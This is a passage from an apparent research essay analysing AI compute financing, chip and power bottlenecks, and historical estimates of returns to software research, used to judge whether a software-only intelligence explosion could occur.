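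Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' compute. The deal's terms also show how much lenders rely on the suppliers. Most of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75 percent interest, while the $4.5 billion it doesn't support, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5 percent. Google gives similar support to the programme's data centres while its own spending exceeds its cash flow.

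Shareholders have been less patient than lenders. Meta's shares fell 7 percent in October 2026 after it raised the lower end of its spending plan, even though its revenue and adjusted earnings beat expectations. Phillips (2026) argues in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that the AI boom now depends on capital markets continuing to fund it.

Several banks expect a sharp slowdown in 2028. *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) reports that JPMorgan expects AI capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, and its quarterly growth to then fall close to zero by early 2028. JPMorgan thinks bond markets are nearing the limit of what they can absorb, and that the industry will need $2.9 trillion of equity over five years, mostly from companies' own cash flow. Morgan Stanley expects cloud companies' spending to grow by just 12 percent in 2028, and an economist at Capital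 Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10 percent.

Such forecasts have a poor recent record. Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose by half that year, from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). Forecasts for 2028 may also be wrong.

The size of the economy limits spending growth more firmly than the bond market does. Epoch AI put total AI capital spending in 2026 at close to $1 trillion, almost 1 percent of world output and 3 percent of American GDP. Four more years of 70 percent growth would take it past $8 trillion, or 7 to 8 percent of today's world output. Unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, spending growth has to slow well before then.

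### Chips, power and people

AI companies can't always buy more chips, even when they have the money. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors into one unit. Memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in early 2026. Supply can still jump when a bottleneck eases. The total computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

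The leading developers' share of the world's chips can't keep rising for long either. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share reaches 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five.

Power demand has grown just as steeply. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that capacity kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, whereas JPMorgan expects the whole industry to add 151 gigawatts between 2027 and 2031. OpenAI already plans to grow more slowly than that. It expects its capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12 at the end of the year, capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold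 a year since the end of 2025.

Construction delays have already affected spending. Microsoft lowered its planned capital spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Researchers are harder to count, and nobody has a good estimate of how many more the field could absorb. A company that expands its staff 1.6-fold a year has 110 times as many people after ten years, so even this slower growth can't last long. Company hiring also overstates the field's growth when companies recruit from each other, as Meta did in 2025 when it offered top researchers enormous pay packages. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta adds to Meta's research input without increasing the field's total.

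### The case for a slowdown around 2030

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because larger projects take longer. A developer can rent a small number of chips almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion worth in about half a year. A data centre that costs $10 billion or more takes two to three years to build, including its power supply, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year.

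Investors who are unsure of the returns will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait to see what the resulting AI earns, and then decide whether to continue. Longer projects make each round take longer. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With the delays included, it would get there in about 2035.

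Epoch AI also gave reasons the effect might be smaller. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas projects of that size usually take up to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the funding, and better measures of AI's economic value could let investors decide sooner.

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, reaches a similar date from the cost of a training system, the set of chips used to train one model. The computing power of the largest systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounted for 1.4-fold of that and bigger budgets for the rest. A system that costs about $25 billion in 2026 would have a $140 billion successor in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and a $770 billion one in 2030, which he thinks nobody will fund unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, computing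 power would grow only 1.4-fold a year. After growing 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, it would take until about 2050 to grow another 2,000-fold.

A commenter on the post thinks this exaggerates the slowdown, because chip makers' profit margins would shrink if demand stopped growing so fast, and chip factories would still expand. They expect computing power to keep growing about 1.56-fold a year. Nesov replies that lower margins would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

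Since then, spending has grown faster than either argument assumed. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. AI revenue now covers much more of the spending, so a $140 billion system looks more plausible than it did. But the $770 billion system would still cost more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026. The past year's evidence is a reason to expect the slowdown a year or more later, but it does not show how budgets could keep doubling through the 2030s without much faster economic growth.

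### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI capabilities. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months.

In their model, the horizon Y depends on effective training compute, A · C, where C is the compute used for training and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. A follows the Jones law with experiment compute E as the only research input, so in the long run A grows at r times the growth rate of E.

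If a company divides its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate n, and effective compute grows at n + r · n. Let η (eta) be the percentage rise in the horizon from 1 percent more effective compute. Then

growth rate of Y = η · (1 + r) · n

Compute investment thus contributes to progress in two ways, through bigger training runs and through the experiments that improve the algorithms. The horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at steady rates in the data, so if r is constant, η must have been constant too. If η stays constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon.

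To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. They estimated η at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute raises the horizon 2.8-fold.

With r at 0.95, a cited estimate for OpenAI, and compute growing fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every seven months, which roughly matches the historical trend. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon takes nearly 14 months to double.

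One forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept to its old trend. AI that completes them 80 percent of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they need falls in the slow period.

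Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. If their numbers keep growing at the old rate, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Levelling off would matter much more. The largest models in the two families showed some of it, and if η falls as compute rises, the delay to week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

The projection may place the slowdown too early, for two reasons. OpenAI's spending forecast dates from September 2025, before the surge in revenue and investment in 2026, so the slowdown may start later. The model also assumes that software progress adjusts at once when compute growth changes, which is reasonable only while compute grows fast. With λ at 0.6, half of the adjustment in 1/g takes ten months at fourfold growth, but more than three years at 1.4-fold growth. A severe slowdown in compute growth would therefore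 affect the time horizon later than the projection implies.

Most importantly, the model rules out a software-only explosion by assumption. Compute is the only input in its research equation, so even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would not speed up progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecast is valid only until such an explosion begins, if one ever does. Their results show how much a slowdown in input growth would delay AI progress if that progress is input-driven, but can't be used as evidence that it is.

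### What a spending plateau would look like

The stock of chips would keep growing for years even if capital spending stopped growing. Companies order chips and buildings long before they use them. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year, though this includes energy and other supplies. JPMorgan notes that much of the money raised in 2027 will pay for projects in 2028. Even after deliveries level off, each year's chips add to those already running, and a dollar buys more computing power each year.

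The next table starts when chip deliveries level off. Until then, new capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year. Afterwards, companies spend a constant amount each year, and each year's chips offer 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar as the previous year's. We assume that no chips wear out and that research input grows in proportion to the stock of chips, and we again set λ to 0.6 and β to 0.5.

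| Years after deliveries level off | Growth of chip stock in the past year | Growth rate of software efficiency (g) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Long run | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

The sum, which is the growth rate of effective compute, takes about five years to halve. On a chart of capabilities, the line would bend slowly, with no clear break in the year when spending stopped growing. Time spent learning to use larger systems and training new models would delay the bend further. Another commenter on Nesov's post expects that if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress will not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

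Developers could keep increasing training compute for a time even if the overall supply of chips stopped growing. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that they could keep raising it fivefold a year for one or two more years just by using a larger share of their chips for training. They could also take chips from less advanced companies or from their own customers.

Steady progress in the first year or two after a plateau would therefore fit either input-driven or returns-driven acceleration. If capabilities kept speeding up for several years after growth in the leading developers' own compute had slowed, growth in purchased inputs could no longer explain the acceleration.

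## Estimates of returns from the history of software

If hiring and chip purchases level off, whether progress in AI software keeps accelerating depends largely on the returns to research, r. People still do part of the research, so nobody can yet observe r under full automation. Researchers instead estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew.

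### Dividing one growth rate by another

Along a steady path g = r · n, where n is the growth rate of research input, so the simplest estimate is

r = g / n

Tadepalli applies it to the leading AI companies. For g, Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency growth and gets 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold. For n, the growth of staff since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 gives 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. So

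r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the threshold for acceleration under full automation.

The estimate of r is sensitive to g. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, g is 1.10 and r is 1.28. If it grows 10-fold, g is 2.30 and r is 2.68. If it only doubles, r is 0.81. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. As a rough check, this gives a g of 0.94 a year and, with the same staff growth, an r of 1.09.

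Dividing software growth by research input growth also assumes that software progress has had time to adjust to the growth of research. Suppose the true r is 1.2, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, and research input has long grown at 0.30 a year. Then companies start hiring faster, which raises the growth of research input to 0.86 a year. Over the next three years, software efficiency grows at an average of 0.55 a year, so division gives an r of 0.64. Over the following three years, division gives 1.00. Estimates from the years just after a hiring boom begins can therefore be much too low.

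### From chess to language models

The best data come from computer chess, where using division leads to the opposite error. Erdil and colleagues studied the open-source chess engine Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They converted its gains in playing strength into the extra computing speed that would have had the same effect, which gave them 255 data points on software efficiency. They measured research input by counting the tests run each day on Fishtest, the project's main testing platform.

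Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the whole Jones law to the data. They allowed for random variation and sudden jumps, because Stockfish had improved abruptly in 2020, when it began using a neural network to evaluate positions. The fit gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

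The two answers differ so much because λ is low, which makes software progress slow to adjust. With these values, 1/g takes about eight years to make half of its adjustment, and the record covers only eleven years. An r of 0.83 implies a long-run growth rate of about 0.19, so most of Stockfish's growth rate of 0.55 would come from early progress that fades.

The estimate of 0.83 is little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the chess data do not rule out an r above 1. Testing and progress are linked (p = 0.004), but this may be partly because developers test more when they have promising ideas. Tests also take computer time, so the amount of testing reflects computing power as well as the number of researchers.

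There is much less data for fields closer to modern AI. Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which software learns by trial and error), linear programming, and SAT solvers, which search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. They used a Bayesian method, which starts from a wide range of possible values and narrows it to fit the data. The starting range for r was roughly 0.03 to 37.5, with a median of 1.

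Even the single rates were sometimes rough. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues relied on another paper's finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. They then assumed that efficiency had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) made similar estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that the central values of these estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

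In their Forethought report on a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson review most of the estimates by Erdil and colleagues and add a rough one for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. They advise being especially skeptical of this estimate.

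They then adjusted for gains that most efficiency data miss. They thought faster-running models and better use of trained models might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities perhaps by another factor of two. Their best guess for r was about 1 to 4, which they lowered to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of hardware. These adjustments are all informed guesses.

| Study | Field and data | Measure of research input | Method | r | Interval (90% unless noted) |
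|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | Fit of the Jones law | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | Bayesian | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | Bayesian | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | Bayesian | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
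| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | Bayesian | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Authors of papers | Bayesian | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | Bayesian | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Authors of papers | Bayesian | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Algorithms in general | Programming jobs and degrees | Division | 4 | none given |
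| Forethought | AI software, with adjustments | Mixed | Judgement | 1–4 | 0.5–2 with fixed hardware |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | Company staff | Division | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

Most of the central values are above 1, but the studies are far from independent. Forethought's review draws heavily on Erdil and colleagues, who use the same method and the same kind of author count as Ho and Whitfill. Forethought's later model of an intelligence explosion uses 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and Tadepalli traces that value to computer vision too. If author counts are misleading, most of the estimates in the table are wrong in the same direction.

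The intervals also don't account for the possibility that the Jones law or the chosen measures are wrong. Each field has only one rate of progress, which isn't enough to check whether the law fits that field.

Estimating λ and β separately from these data is even harder. If software efficiency and research input both grow steadily, any pair of values with the right ratio fits equally well. This helps explain how Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ could average as high as 1.40. Erdil and colleagues show that 67 yearly observations of American productivity contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three observations of unrelated series would. Since the speed of an explosion depends on λ − β, the historical data provide a better estimate of whether growth would accelerate than of how fast it would do so.

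### How fast does AI software improve?

The growth of efficiency is the least certain part of the ratio, and in Tadepalli's simulations it matters more than all the other inputs combined. Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in 2026, including two of his own studies with colleagues, one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and one by Scher. The last column of the next table divides each estimate by Tadepalli's staff growth of 0.86:

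| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute for the same capability | Interval | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 1.28 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) | 1.28 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) | 2.08 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, alternative method | 20-fold | 7 to 40 (95%) | 3.48 |
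| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) | 3.48 |
| Ho, 2026, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 2.68 |

Ho's range of 2 to 50 implies an r between 0.81 and 4.55, and he suggests that his best guess could easily change.

The estimates differ so much partly because there is little good data. Researchers need to know each model's capability, release date and training compute, but companies often keep training compute secret. Benchmarks also become too easy within a few years, so it is hard to follow one measure for long.

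One method is to choose a level of capability and track how much compute developers need to reach it. This often leaves only a few models to compare, and the results can be absurd. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would rise 244-million-fold.

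Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, so their results depend on the model's assumptions. In one paper, Ho and his colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good software on any given date. Whitfill objected that this could greatly bias the result in either direction, and Ho acknowledges that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

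The lower estimates also leave out much of the progress in post-training. A developer first trains a language model on huge amounts of text (pre-training) and then refines it (post-training), for example by teaching it to reason through problems. Early reasoning models improved efficiency roughly 10-fold on some mathematics and science tests. Anthropic has informally put post-training progress at 3-fold a year, without explaining how it got that figure. If pre-training also improves 3-fold a year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and r rises from 1.28 to 2.56. But post-training takes compute too, and developers publish too little about it for anyone to measure the trend.

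Better data may account for much of the improvement in software efficiency. At 10-fold a year, efficiency would have risen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that the two models' designs differ enough to explain this. He finds it plausible that most of the gain came from better training data, as Beren Millidge has argued, though he isn't sure this works quantitatively.

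Gains from data belong in the numerator of r, but the work of producing the data is also a research input. AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. Counts of authors or AI company staff leave out most of the people who do this work. If the number of data workers has grown faster than the number of staff, the usual estimates of r are too high.

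Some of the measured gain may also be an accounting effect. Developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3 percent of its training compute, but that 3 percent does not include the compute used to train BERT. A company that needed a new, larger model for each round of distillation would save much less compute. Growth in training compute may account for another part of the measured progress, which would also bias r upward.

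### Counting the researchers

A study that misses a constant share of researchers, such as half of them every year, still gets the right growth rate. The estimate is wrong when the number of uncounted researchers grows faster or slower than the number counted.

Author counts can mismeasure research input because AI fields borrow from each other. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted authors of papers that the OpenAlex database labels as both computer vision and deep learning. That leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also improved vision software. Suppose efficiency grows at 1.0 a year and the number of counted authors at 0.8, which gives an r of 1.25. If the total number of contributors grew at only 0.5, the true r is 2. An author count also gives a student with one paper the same weight as the field's best researcher.

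Company staff counts include the people who build the leading models, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that not all staff are researchers. If a company expands its sales team faster than its research team, the total overstates the growth in research staff and makes r look too low. Staff counts also leave out university researchers, whose published ideas companies can use for free.

Even the growth of total staff is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of two- to threefold growth a year at the leading companies. With efficiency growing at 0.92, r is 1.33 if staff doubles each year and 0.84 if it triples. For OpenAI alone, Tadepalli cites growth of about 2.3-fold, but Whitfill and colleagues used 1.6-fold, which would raise r to 1.96.

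Cunningham and colleagues recommend a broader measure that also includes the compute used for experiments and for running AI researchers. It weights the growth of each input by its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute makes up the rest and grows fourfold a year, research input grows by about 1.21 a year in log terms, and r falls from 1.07 to 0.76. The lower value describes research in which both staff and compute grow, so comparing it with the threshold for AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would be misleading.

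### Cheaper to train or cheaper to run

The number of AI researchers a company can run on its chips depends on how little compute each one uses while working (inference efficiency), not on training efficiency. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, and that nobody knows whether returns are similar for inference efficiency.

In image recognition, the compute needed to run a system and the compute needed to train one fell at nearly the same rate. Forethought cites OpenAI measurements in which the requirement for running a system fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. The requirement for training fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

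For language models, the comparison is less clear. Forethought cites a halving time of about 8 months for training compute and 3.6 months for the price of running a model of fixed quality. But the price also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, so Eth and Davidson settled on about 6 months for both training and running models. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, this gives an r of 1.61. Prices also fall at very different rates depending on the task. Chan and colleagues cite declines of 9- to 900-fold a year for different levels of capability.

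Tadepalli's main estimate is more relevant to an explosion. It tracks the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of better hardware. That compute fell about 3.2-fold a year, which alone would give an r of 1.36. The data cover only a few openly available models over about a year and a half, so Tadepalli pooled this estimate with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowered r to 1.07.

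Training and inference efficiency can also move in opposite directions. A reasoning model can improve its answers by thinking longer, so it may need less training to reach a given score but more compute for each answer. Forethought warns that the first AI able to automate research might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. A company could then have a highly capable AI researcher but be able to run far fewer copies of it than its training efficiency would suggest.

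### Will past returns last?

Even a perfect estimate of past returns would not show what r will be after AI takes over the research. Returns could fall because some improvements can happen only once. Tadepalli gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data. Other improvements have limited room to continue. Cunningham and colleagues note that if the code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50 percent efficient, it can improve at most twofold.

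A part of the system that AI can't improve may also limit overall progress. Suppose two processes each use half of a company's compute, and AI makes one of them a million times as efficient but can't improve the other. Total efficiency only doubles. Progress on the first process could look explosive in the company's measurements shortly before overall progress stalled.

Davidson lowered one estimate of r from 3 to about 1.7 to allow for a fixed scale of hardware. He lowered it further because he expects returns to diminish more steeply over time, as they already do in most fields outside software. In the analysis that Forethought used, nearly half of algorithm families had seen almost no efficiency gains in several decades, while around a quarter had doubled in efficiency at least once a year. Researchers may choose unusually successful fields when they estimate r.

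The main argument against an early decline in returns is that today's software is probably far from its limits. Eth and Davidson expect that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses while growing up. If so, there is much room for improvement in how AI learns. A new approach can also restart progress in a field after older methods stop producing gains. For example, the chess engine Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020 and improved by more than a smooth trend would have predicted.

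Better research judgement could raise the returns. Eth and Davidson suggest that plentiful AI researchers could find mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and compare each result with everything the company has learned before. If this reduces duplicated work, it raises λ and therefore r. If better AI instead makes each researcher more productive, the gain appears in φ, which measures how research input responds to A and which we can't estimate from data on human research.

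No study has tracked r for AI software over time. If efficiency growth rose from 3-fold to 10-fold a year while staff growth stayed the same, r would seem to have doubled, but the 3-fold estimate covers only pre-training, and Ho isn't sure how much of the difference is a real speed-up. The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth can also rise after a hiring boom even if r hasn't changed, as it did from 0.64 to 1.00 in the earlier example.

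In computer hardware, r may have fallen over time. Forethought cites an r of about 7 for hardware over its longer history and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, but these are different products and both values may be too high. For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and to count researchers separately from engineers. Several years of such figures would let researchers estimate r for successive periods and see whether it is falling.

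## Experiments and laboratory data on the role of compute

The usual estimates of r assume that all software progress came from research. But training compute grew over the same years, and some new methods may save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If so, part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, and the estimates of r are too high for a world in which compute stops growing.

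Economists call this an identification problem. Two causes rose together, so the historical record can't show how much each one contributed. Suppose that a 1 percent increase in training compute raises measured efficiency by s percent without any new ideas. If training compute grows at rate c and research input at rate n, measured efficiency grows at

g = r · n + s · c

Dividing by n, as the simplest estimates do, gives r + s · c/n instead of r. For example, if r is 0.8, s is 0.3, n is 0.86 and training compute grows fivefold a year (c = 1.61), the result is 1.36, which is above the threshold for acceleration on fixed compute, although the true r is below it.

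### Gains that grow with scale

Researchers can separate the two causes by training models with old and new methods at several sizes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for language models to explain an earlier estimate that models needed 22,000 times less training compute in 2023 than in 2012 to perform equally well.

The researchers began with ablation experiments, in which they swapped single components of a small Transformer for other versions and measured how much compute each choice saved. The Transformer is the neural-network design behind most language models since 2017. Most changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the move to the Transformer from the older LSTM design, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold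 gain, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for three things they didn't test (better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and models that use only some of their parts at a time) brought the total to about 76-fold, which still left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and his co-authors trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Epoch AI, citing an earlier version of the paper, reports an advantage of 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. The revised paper gives 7.9-fold and 29-fold for similar amounts of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplied the advantage by roughly 2.5. The gains from most later changes to the Transformer didn't grow this way with scale. A version with 2017-style components improved with scale almost as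 quickly as a modern one.

The other gain that grew with scale came from a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data. Developers who followed the older rule, published in 2020, would have wasted more compute as their training runs got bigger. The next table extends both trends to the scale of 2023's training runs, about 10^22 operations:

| Source of gain | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
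|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better split between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88 percent of the total. At 10^16 operations, the same inventions give only about a 20-fold gain.

A developer could therefore keep using one design, train it with more compute each year, and appear to make steady software progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern Transformer's advantage over LSTMs would grow by about 63 percent a year this way. Dividing that growth by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth would give an r of 0.57, even without any new invention. The same models would show no progress if they were measured against another Transformer.

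The extrapolation is the weakest step. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figures lie about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 operations, an error of up to 25 percent in either direction in the difference between the two slopes could put the total gain anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers but very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTMs might shrink the gap.

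According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the earlier version of the paper implies that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. With training runs fixed at 10^18 operations, it would have risen only 155-fold. This lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13, so any r based on the faster trend would roughly halve, for example from 1.28 to about 0.65. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so progress at that scale would look much slower if the count began after its invention.

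This doesn't necessarily make an explosion less likely. A company that stopped buying chips today would still have an enormous number, and a new method that works best at large scale would deliver its full advantage at once. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the Transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one might then outperform an LSTM 100-fold. Today's larger training runs may also make it possible to find methods that nobody could have recognized earlier, in which case past returns are a poor guide to future ones.

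However, finding such methods may take large experiments. A method that looks ordinary in a small test can turn out to be excellent at scale. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas that look good in small models disappoint in large ones. If both problems are common, a fixed stock of chips limits the search for new methods as well as the gains from them.

### Gains from better data

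Better training data can improve a model without more compute. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge attributes most of the measured progress to better data, but also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer methods with the gains from newer data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, training was 12 times as efficient with the newest data as with the oldest, but only 3.7 times as efficient with the newest recipe as with the oldest.

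Together, the new recipe and new data improved efficiency by 57 percent a year at a fixed amount of compute. With staff growth of 0.86, that gives an r of about 0.52, well below 1. This is only a rough check, because the staff figure comes from leading AI companies since late 2022, while the experiment used public methods and data from a longer period. But it does remove compute growth from the numerator.

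The experiment leaves out much of what companies now do. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data, data from human experts or reinforcement learning, which they credit with many of the gains of the past two years. Some model improvements also have little effect on efficiency in small runs but keep very large runs from breaking down.

Data gains may not continue at the same pace either. Most of the collections were selected from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed supply of text. Large models may also benefit less from strict filtering because they have room to learn from mediocre text. On the other hand, AI researchers could test many ways of choosing data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it.

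Recent products also count against the view that progress needs ever larger training runs. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's models kept improving for 18 months through post-training. But OpenAI greatly increased the compute it used for reinforcement learning over that time, so this progress still took more compute, even though the base model stayed the same.

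### What four AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu looked at what companies bought as compute got cheaper to see how easily chips can replace researchers. If chips are an easy replacement, a company should buy many more of them per researcher when they become cheaper relative to researchers. If each is of little use without the other, the ratio of chips to researchers should barely change.

They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Let K be a company's research compute, H its staff, w the wage and p the price of a unit of compute. A company that minimizes its costs then follows

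ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which appeared earlier in the constant-elasticity formula. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When compute halved in price relative to wages, companies used about six times as much of it per employee. On this measure, compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

The second version counts experiments instead of operations. As the leading models grew, an experiment close to their size needed more compute, so its price rose faster than wages even though each operation got cheaper. Companies kept paying for such experiments and did not replace them with people. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that are useful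 only in fixed proportions. On this measure, compute and labor are strong complements.

If AI can replace human researchers and research compute stays fixed, the conditions for a software-only explosion are:

| Elasticity (σ) | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r must exceed 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's weight in research must exceed 1 |
| Below 1 | β must be negative |

If labour's weight is one third, the middle case needs an r above 3. The last case is far more demanding because it needs a negative β, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software advances. Growth would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, so their second estimate would nearly rule out an explosion.

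Davidson's reply that better software lets the same chips run more experiments is much weaker against the second version. Efficiency gains make each experiment more powerful, but they do the same for the leading model it has to match, so the two effects cancel. Extrapolating from small experiments helps only if AI keeps getting better at it. Researchers who can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many, but if that ratio never improves, the number of useful experiments still stops growing.

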